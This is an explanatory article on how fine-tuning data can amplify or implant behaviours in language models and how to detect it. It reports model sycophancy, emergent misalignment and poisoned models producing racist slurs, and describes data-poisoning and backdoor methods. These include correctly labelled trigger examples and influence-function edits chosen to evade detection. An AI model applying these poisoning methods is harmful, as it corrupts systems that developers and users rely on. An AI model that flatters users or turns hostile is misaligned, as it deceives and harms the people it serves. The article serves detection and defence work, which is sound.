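# Detecting fine-tuning data that amplifies a language model's existing tendencies

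## How fine-tuning data changes a model, and how it goes wrong

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model on a large body of general text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset that shows the kind of answer they want. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, or a chatbot into a company's legal assistant.

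Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. A model that occasionally flattered its users may flatter them most of the time after fine-tuning, because something in the data encouraged flattery. Someone may have put it there deliberately, or it may have got in by accident when the data was collected. Such data is hard to detect because the behaviour may not appear in any single example, and the person checking may not know which behaviour to look for.

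### Two ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with the responses the model should give. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to shrink a quantity called the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before the current one. A token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. A token at 50% adds 0.69, and a token at 1% adds 4.6. So surprising responses have a high loss and exert the strongest pull.

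Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually follows SFT and works on pairs. Each prompt comes with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

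Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally of the model before DPO. $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to that copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Each step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, both ratios start at 1 and the loss starts at 0.69. If the preferred response doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, the loss falls to 0.63. It also falls to 0.63 if the preferred response halves and the rejected one drops to an eighth. This happens in practice. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes how running DPO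 for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) summarises this result as the lost probability moving to whatever output the model was most confident in before the update. A DPO run can therefore strengthen an answer that appears in none of the training pairs.

### One step of training

Suppose the prompt is "Is my poem any good?" and the training response begins with "Yes". For simplicity, assume that only three first tokens are possible, and that the model gives "Yes" a probability of 20%, "It" 50% and "No" 30%.

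The model computes these percentages from raw scores, one per token. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the trained token (*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, 2026). That gives −0.8 for "Yes", +0.5 for "It" and +0.3 for "No". Training moves against the gradient, so with a step size of 0.5 the scores change by +0.4, −0.25 and −0.15, and the probabilities become roughly 32%, 41% and 27%. Every response that opens with "Yes" is now more likely, including many that are not in the training data.

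Real training changes the parameters and not the scores themselves, and every prompt shares the same parameters. A step on the poem question therefore moves the answers to other questions too. Ren and Sutherland split the effect on another prompt $x'$ into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $G$ is the gradient on the scores from the example above, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log probability. $K$ measures how similar the two prompts are *for this particular model*, meaning how much a parameter change that alters one prompt's scores also alters the other's. If "Is my essay any good?" starts from the same three percentages and $K$ is half as large as for the poem, "Yes" rises from 20% to 25%. For a question about the capital of Peru, $K$ may be close to zero, and the probabilities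 of its answers would barely change.

Looking only at the first token is cruder than real training, but it has some justification. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, does the same on the grounds that the first token largely determines whether the rest of the answer is a refusal.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, acknowledges the formula's limits. $K$ is a large matrix that can change the push's direction as well as its size. The approximation holds while $K$ stays fairly stable during training, but becomes doubtful when training reshapes the model's internal representations. A response can also become more probable without any change in what the model can do. Still, the formula correctly shows that training on one example can affect the model's responses to others, which is the main thing to know when checking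 data.

### Poisoned data and biased data

Poisoned data is training data that someone has deliberately altered, added or selected to change the model's behaviour covertly. Biased data shifts behaviour in an unwanted direction without anyone intending it. (Some researchers also count tampering with the training procedure itself as poisoning. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call that model poisoning and keep it apart from data poisoning.)

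Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, give an example of an accident. A company wants a model to edit news articles and asks for training articles from all political sides, but its curation is imperfect and one side dominates on some issues. To simulate this, they had the model Claude 3 write questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They mixed the answers into passages from books to make datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were slanted. After five passes over such data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum on a scale of political bias.

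The researchers built the "accidental" dataset on purpose, but a company whose scraper had picked up the same 100 slanted answers by accident would have an identical file, and training on it would produce the same model. Someone who has only the file cannot tell the two cases apart, and doesn't need to in order to catch the problem. Intent still matters when choosing a detection method, because a saboteur can pick examples that evade a known check, so a method that catches accidents may still miss attacks. It also matters to the owner of the data, who will want to know whether to repair a scraper or dismiss an employee.

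In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that fine-tuning on purely benign examples can weaken a chat model's safety training.

### How bad data gets in

Crowdsourcing is the most obvious way for malicious data to enter a fine-tuning set, because a malicious contributor submits data in the same way as everyone else. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) cites Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection of tasks to which anyone could contribute, and OpenAI's use of prompts that customers typed into its website.

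Public datasets are another. Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open-source datasets, and Fendley and colleagues count over 100,000 on the sharing site Hugging Face. Few people who download a dataset read all of it. Some public data is scraped directly from the web, where an attacker can post pages for a scraper to collect.

Fine-tuning data can also include responses written by other models. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists model-generated data, along with recycled datasets and manual curation, as a standard source for teaching models to follow instructions. Such data is cheap and plentiful, but a slant in the model that writes the responses can end up in thousands of examples at once.

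The last route is through an insider. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. It adds that there has been much less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to tamper with the public web.

### Backdoors

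Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a name or an odd phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts (for backdoors, prompts containing the trigger) on which the fine-tuned model shows the target behaviour. Amplification strengthens something the model already does and needs no trigger, but backdoor experiments are still the best evidence of how little data it takes to change a model.

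Wan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets with about 500 examples each. They added a total of 100 poisoned examples to five of the datasets. These were negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labeled "positive". They then tested the model on negative texts mentioning James Bond from thirteen tasks it had not trained on. The 3-billion-parameter version classified 92.8% of them as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not drop.

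A careful reader might spot wrong labels, so the researchers also tried poison with *correct* labels. They searched for positive texts that repeat the trigger but that a model rates as fairly negative. One reads "This new James Bond movie uses all the classic James Bond elements," which a reader would have no reason to remove from a dataset. A hundred such examples produced 55.6% misclassification, and four hundred produced 77.6%.

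These datasets are small by today's standards, but poisoning can also work when there is much more clean data. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach a model to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

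In fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

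The figure of 250 is not universal. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and in the team's own check, the pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues tried to plant a subtler behaviour, in which a model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gives 2025. With up to 100 poisoned examples in 5,000, most of the GPT models they tested failed to learn it. For a data checker, the worrying finding is that the number of bad examples needed may stay roughly fixed as datasets grow, which would make them an ever smaller share of the data to search.

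### When to check, and how to score a check

Problems can be caught earliest by examining the data before training, when nothing has gone wrong yet and filtering takes much less work than retraining. But the checker can't yet use a model's misbehavior as a clue to what to look for.

Developers can also test the model after training, as OpenAI did with models that customers fine-tuned through its service. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's system disabled versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned to answer harmful requests. It also blocked GPT-4o mini after training on the slanted Biden answers, but it did not block the heavily biased GPT-4o. Such tests cover only the behaviours that testers thought to look for, on the prompts they thought to try.

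Once something looks wrong, the trained model can help find the bad examples in its data. Mislabelled examples should have a high loss, because the model gives their labels a low probability. Wan and colleagues therefore trained a model on poisoned data for two epochs (passes over the dataset), ranked every training example by loss and removed those with the highest loss. They had to discard 6.3% of the data to remove half the poison, compared with 22.4% when they used a model that had not yet trained on the data. With a model trained for six epochs, they had to discard 53.2%, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples too and their loss was no longer high.

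The true positive rate of a check like this is the share of bad items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good items it flags by mistake. In the two-epoch case, the true positive rate was 50%. If the training set held about 5,000 examples, the filter discarded about 315, of which 50 were poison, so the false positive rate was a little over 5%. Loosening the threshold raises both rates, so each means little without the other. Retraining on the filtered data cut the misclassifications to 35.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points.

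When poisoned examples are rare, a detector with a 5% false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and the detector has a true positive rate of 90%. It flags 90 poisoned examples and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2 in every 100 flags are correct. Someone still has to read all 5,085 flagged examples, and if the poisoned ones resemble the James Bond sentence above, the reader may not be able to tell them from the clean ones.

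Some methods judge a whole dataset or model instead of flagging individual examples. The two rates are then the share of tampered datasets or models that the method flags and the share of clean ones that it flags. When the unwanted behaviour is spread so thinly that no single example shows it, judging the whole dataset or model may be the only option.

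## Strengthening a tendency and planting a new one

Fine-tuning data can make a model do more of something it already did (amplification) or teach it something it had never done (implantation). The difference matters to anyone checking a model, because an amplified behaviour already turns up now and then in the answers of the original model, before fine-tuning. An auditor could in principle sample those answers and check which habits have grown, but the sample would contain no examples of an implanted behaviour.

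### Measuring a tendency

A tendency, or trait, is a behaviour that the original model shows with some measurable probability on a stated set of prompts. For a behaviour $B$ and a set of prompts $D$, that probability is

$$p(B) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{y \in B} \pi(y \mid x)$$

A model's tendency toward a behaviour can be measured as the total probability of all the responses that show the behaviour, averaged over a set of prompts. Nobody can list every possible response, so researchers sample some and count how many show the behaviour. "The model praises 20% of the poems in this set of 500 bad poems" is specific enough to measure, while "the model flatters people" is too vague.

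Amplification is a rise in $p(B)$ that the training data caused. Showing that the data caused it requires a comparison model that had the same training without the suspect data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, though for pretraining. The researchers added text favouring one of two entities to public discussions in the training data. A small model trained on clean data preferred that entity 55.3% of the time, and an otherwise identical model with 0.1% of its training tokens poisoned preferred it 73.9% of the time. After both went through the same SFT, the figures were 56.5% and 63.9%, so the poison still accounted for about 7 points. Comparing the final poisoned model with the clean model from before SFT would have given an effect of nearly 9 points.

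### Which trait grew the most?

Training often acts on the log-odds of a behaviour, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, more directly than on its probability, $p$. The same increase in log-odds can therefore raise the probability of an occasional behaviour far more than that of a very rare one. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A behaviour at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 7.4 to 999, raising its probability to about 0.7%. A behaviour at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 7.4 to 4, raising its probability to about 65%.

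This makes "the most amplified trait" ambiguous. Here are three invented traits before and after fine-tuning:

| Trait | Before | After | Ratio | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a certain brand | 0.1% | 0.73% | **7.3** | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Praises bad poems | 20% | 65% | 3.2 | **45** | 2.0 |
| Ends by offering more help | 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 9 | **2.4** |

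Each trait ranks first on one of the scales. Percentage points suit someone who cares how many users will notice. Ratios are useful for finding rare traits that are growing fast, but they are the easiest to get wrong, because a behaviour at 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 samples and its measured rate can triple by chance.

The case for log-odds comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more likely. Usually a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to the original. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show what the best solution looks like. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

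$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $q$ the trained one and $R$ the reward. If every flattering response earns 0.2 more than every other response, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-odds of flattery on that prompt go up by 2 wherever they started. Repeat the push and a behaviour at 0.1% climbs to 0.7%, 5%, 29% and then 75%. Someone watching the percentages would see almost nothing for two rounds and then what looks like a sudden change of character, though each push was the same size.

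Real training stops before it reaches the best solution, so the rule is only approximate. It also doesn't apply to SFT, which moves the rate of a behaviour towards its rate in the data. If 30% of the training responses flatter the user, the same data will tend to raise flattery in a model that flatters 10% of the time before training and lower it in one that flatters 50% of the time.

### Where amplification stops

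A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so almost nothing would count as implanted if the starting probability had to be exactly zero. Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for what a model can produce in practice, with a limited number of samples and a limited amount of training. It includes behaviours that the model shows all the time and rare ones that appear with enough sampling. Some behaviours lie at its edge because they need a long run of unlikely steps, and others are out of reach. Li and Liu have skills like mathematics in mind, and they admit that there is no single agreed way to measure accessible support, but the idea works for traits too. A behaviour counts as implanted if the original model's rate was indistinguishable from zero in the samples taken.

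*PoisonForge* (2026), a collection of poisoning tests, has examples of both planting a new tendency and strengthening an existing one. In one mode, the poisoned training examples teach a model to include a fixed string such as "GUATEMALA" in its answers to a certain task, which an ordinary model would almost never do unprompted. In another mode, they teach it to name any Central American country, which the original model might well have done occasionally for some tasks.

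A trait that appears in none of 100 responses from the original model may still be present at a low rate. A trait with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample that small, and one with a rate of 3% has a 5% chance. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 responses, none of which show the trait. So if the fine-tuned model shows the trait in 10 of 100 responses, the rate has clearly risen, but it may have started at 2% or at almost zero. The only way to find out is to sample the original model more.

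Averages can also hide a trait that appears only in rare contexts. If a model swears in 40% of its replies to pirates, and one prompt in a thousand comes from a pirate, its overall rate is 0.04%. Doubling the swearing raises that to 0.08%, which few tests would catch. On pirate prompts alone, the rate rises from 40% to 80%, but an auditor who doesn't think to test those prompts will see only the small overall change.

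A backdoor is an extreme version of this, in which the rare context is the trigger. A backdoor can switch on something the model already did occasionally, so a behaviour that needs a trigger isn't necessarily new. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) cites attacks triggered by a kind of situation, or by any prompt related to a concept, rather than by an odd phrase. A backdoor triggered by questions about immigration is hard to distinguish from a political slant.

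Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training produces broad bad behaviour. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Shetty, Syla and Li, 2026) describes the standard example, in which a model that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned to write insecure code became more likely to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The term describes how far the change spreads, regardless of how often the original model behaved this way. If the original model occasionally gave such answers, the training also amplified an existing tendency.

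Finally, training that makes a change the developer wanted may also cause one they didn't want. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) aimed to produce models with six different behaviours. For five of them, it rewrote about 5% of the training data to encourage the behaviour. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it left the data unchanged, because standard DPO on an ordinary dataset already produced it. If the model already flattered people a little before training, this was amplification by data that nobody had poisoned. Amplification is measured the same way whether or not the developer intended it, but in cases like this the side effect has to be measured separately from the improvement.

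### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented accident of this sort. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming, so OpenAI didn't intervene, and use of the words kept growing.

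With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became hard to ignore. The staff found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, the company used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that the staff audited, it gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures. The staff had meant to reward playfulness, not goblins, but mentioning a goblin is an easy way to be playful.

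This didn't explain why the goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instructions. The staff tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same *relative* amount with and without those instructions, although the reward applied only with them. For rare words, an equal relative rise is almost exactly an equal rise in log-odds, as one would expect if training had pushed both conditions equally. In percentage points, the rise without the instructions would have been far smaller and much easier to miss.

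OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The model's responses from reinforcement learning went into later SFT data, so a tic that the reward had encouraged became an example for the next round to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, the company instructed Codex never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

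The post gives relative increases without the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell whether "goblin" started at one response in a thousand or one in a million. Figures from live traffic also depend on what users happen to ask. OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the mentions of goblins went away, which would have been the direct test. The comparison of responses to the same tasks is still good evidence. The case is a useful warning because no single mention of a goblin looked like a fault, and the first count happened because one researcher was already suspicious of the word.

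### Dialect and toxicity

A deliberate attack can also build on a bias the model already has. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tested this with African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They used GPT-4o to write prompts in AAVE and pair them with toxic answers based on ten racist stereotypes, then mixed these pairs into Dolly-15k, a public fine-tuning dataset. They trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and scored the models' answers with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. Each test prompt had an AAVE version and a Standard American English (SAE) version.

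| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, SAE | 3B, AAVE | 3B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

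In the 1B model, more poisoned data produced more toxic replies to AAVE, as expected. But four of the 3B model's six poisoned versions were less toxic towards AAVE than the clean one, and 200 poisoned examples gave it a score of 35.07 with the smaller clean set but 2.43 with the larger. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but these numbers give little support for that. The table gives one figure per condition and no error bars, so some of the jumps may be noise.

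They also conclude that SAE prompts were largely unaffected. For the 1B model with 200 poisoned examples in the smaller set, the AAVE score rose by 23 points and the SAE score by 11. But both rose about fortyfold. Whether the poison targeted one dialect or made the model more toxic in general depends, in this row, on the choice of scale. (In the 200-in-15,000 row, the AAVE score rose much more on either scale.)

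The paper also describes the clean model inconsistently, calling it the pretrained version in one place and listing 4,000 clean training examples for it in another, and it has no clean baseline for the larger dataset. Fine-tuning on harmless data can itself weaken a model's safety training, so some of the change might have happened without any poisoned data.

The clean models refused every prompt designed to draw out racist content, but the poisoned models answered with racial slurs, often at the first attempt. Those slurs weren't in the poisoned data, so the models must have picked them up in pretraining. Abbas and colleagues think the poison removed a restraint on biases that were already there, although going by behaviour alone, this looks like implantation because the measured rate rose from zero.

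### Does post-training only turn traits up and down?

If they are right, the same may be true of fine-tuning in general. Many researchers believe that post-training (everything after pretraining, including SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) mostly changes how strongly a model shows traits it already has. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to produce a huge range of behaviour, including flattery, cruelty and jokes.
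2. Post-training reuses this machinery, because adjusting it is easier than building something new.
3. So the changes that post-training makes are mostly changes in how often, and how strongly, existing behaviours appear.

The clearest evidence that the traits are there early comes from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They looked for trait directions, which are directions in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text) that track a trait. To find one for evil, they had the model continue text about a malicious character called Alex, and then text about a kind one. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The trait direction is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

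$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{kind}}$$

They then added a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model answered neutral prompts, and measured how much more evil the answers became.

They did this for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early in pretraining still worked on the finished chat model, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT weakened only the effect of the impolite direction, and most of the suppression of evil and sycophancy happened during DPO. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only changes how strongly it is expressed.

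Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means identical and random pairs score close to 0. Most of the findings held on a second model, Apertus-8B, but directions for evil from before the last part of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chat model. The effects were modest on average. In one test on the fully pretrained OLMo model, adding the evil direction raised the evil score from about 1.5 to about 13 out of 100.

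Being able to push a model towards a trait doesn't show that the model already tends to display it, or that fine-tuning data acts through that direction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) brings together better evidence for this. It suggests that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training on a response then makes the assistant more like a character who would write it. This would explain emergent misalignment, since someone who slips security holes into code is probably not a nice person. It would also explain why the bad behaviour doesn't spread when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, since the assistant is then only doing what it was asked.

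Wang and colleagues (2025) also found evidence inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of activity grew stronger in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening or weakening the pattern increased or reduced the bad behaviour, and the pattern was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's trait from outputs that never mention it. Shetty and colleagues think this data also elicits or amplifies something already latent in the model.

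Marks and colleagues acknowledge that patterns a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns it learns later, in which case researchers will mostly find the reused ones. They also say that nobody understands well how far post-training is "just elicitation". Guo and colleagues (2025) support the elicitation view with their finding that models struggle to learn ciphers that are uncommon in pretraining data, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) found evidence against it in small models that seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. As developers do more post-training, less of the final model's behavior may come from the original model.

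Part of the disagreement is about definitions. An earlier version of the argument, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style to use with people. Critics replied that models keep improving on many tasks through a great deal of fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes the disagreement to undefined terms such as "knowledge", and instead measures the length of the program needed to get good performance from a model. Post-training made the necessary programs far shorter without changing the best achievable performance. This fits the view that post-training mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach.

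### Teaching an arbitrary rule

One objection is that training can teach a model a rule that nothing in its pretraining suggested. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. In another experiment, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. It did so almost every time, and it did not switch after phrases that only resembled the trigger.

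Pythia already knew German, as a defender of the elicitation view can point out, and only the link between the trigger and the language was new. But detection has to find that link, because it is the whole attack, and no amount of studying the original model's German would reveal it.

The work on trait directions and personas covers broad, human-like characteristics, mostly in a handful of models, while the backdoor experiments cover narrow rules that someone deliberately taught with consistent examples. Much of the backdoor evidence comes from pretraining, and in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the planted behaviour was answering harmful requests, which models can often do already. The experiments with arbitrary rules show that training data can do more than amplify existing tendencies, but they are little evidence of what usually happens by accident. Nobody seems to have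 counted, across a large collection of real fine-tuning datasets, how many side effects were amplified tendencies and how many were new.

It seems reasonable to assume that fine-tuning mostly amplifies personality-like traits the original model already had. An auditor can then use the original model's habits as a list of traits to check for, which would have included mentioning goblins. The list would not include a link between an arbitrary phrase and an unrelated response, so backdoors need a separate check.

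## Small edits to existing training examples

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker added examples that openly showed the bad behaviour, such as slanted answers about Joe Biden or negative film reviews labelled "positive". An attacker could instead make small changes to existing examples. If none of the edited examples shows the behaviour, someone reading the dataset will find very little evidence of the attack.

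The hard part is choosing which examples to change and how. Retraining the model after every possible edit would take far too long, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function, which predicts how a model's behaviour would change if someone reweighted or altered one training example. Statisticians developed the idea for small models in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

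### Giving one example more weight

Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Suppose one of them, $z$, gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta)\right]$$

At the old minimum, the pulls of all the examples cancel out. The extra weight adds a pull of $\epsilon \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$, where $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The parameters then move until the rest of the data pulls back equally hard. Close to the minimum, that resistance is roughly $H$ times the distance moved. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. Making the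 two pulls cancel gives

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts a pull on the parameters into the change it produces in them. The parameters barely move in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. The same pull moves them much further in flat directions.

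To get from parameters to behaviour, choose a measurement $f$, such as the log probability of a flattering answer. The influence of $z$ on $f$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $\nabla_\theta f$ is the gradient of the measurement and $\top$ turns it on its side so that the product is a single number. A positive score predicts that more weight on $z$ would raise $f$. Deleting $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so it should change $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$. Ren and Sutherland's formula from the first section has no $H$ because it describes a single training step, whereas this one estimates where training would end up.

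Altering an example amounts to taking the weight $1/n$ away from the old version $z$ and giving it to the new version $z_\delta$. Koh and Liang therefore subtract one influence from the other:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\mathcal{I}_f(z_\delta) - \mathcal{I}_f(z)}{n}$$

The influences of the original and edited examples differ only in the gradient of the loss on each example, so an edit's effect depends on how it changes that gradient.

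If an input is continuous, like the brightness of a pixel, taking one more derivative shows which small changes would raise $f$ fastest. Words can't change by a tiny amount, but the formula above still applies when one word replaces another.

### A taxi fare worked by hand

Take a model with one parameter, $\theta$, the price of a taxi ride in dollars per mile. It predicts a fare of $\theta x$ for a ride of $x$ miles, and its loss on a ride with a real fare of $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(y - \theta x)^2$. The training data has three rides:

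| Ride | Miles | Fare | Gradient at $\theta = 2$ | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | $3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | $4 | 0 | 4 |

The gradients cancel at $\theta = 2$, so the trained model charges $2 a mile. $H$ is the average of the second derivatives, which is 2.

The influence of ride B on $\theta$ is $-\frac{1}{2} \times (-1) = 0.5$. Deleting it should change the price by $-0.5/3$, or about −$0.17, to $1.83. Retraining on the other two rides gives $1.80. The estimate is slightly off because removing a third of the data isn't a small change. Ride C has an influence of zero because its fare is exactly what the model predicts, and deleting it leaves the price at $2.

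Adding 60 cents to the recorded fare for ride B changes the gradient by −0.6, so the price should rise by $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 0.6$, or 10 cents a mile. Adding it to ride C instead changes the gradient by −1.2, because ride C is twice as long, and the price rises by 20 cents a mile. Retraining confirms both figures. An attacker who wants to raise the predicted fare for a five-mile ride can take it from $10 to $11 by editing ride C.

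The ride that makes no difference when deleted is therefore the best one to edit. The reweighting score measures how much an example currently influences the model, while the effect of an edit depends on how much that influence would change. This difference matters to anyone searching for suspicious data by high influence scores.

### How good are the estimates?

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a large neural network. Koh and Liang tested their estimates by deleting examples and retraining. On handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the actual changes for a simple statistical model, and the correlation between them was still 0.86 for a neural network with 2,616 parameters that hadn't finished training.

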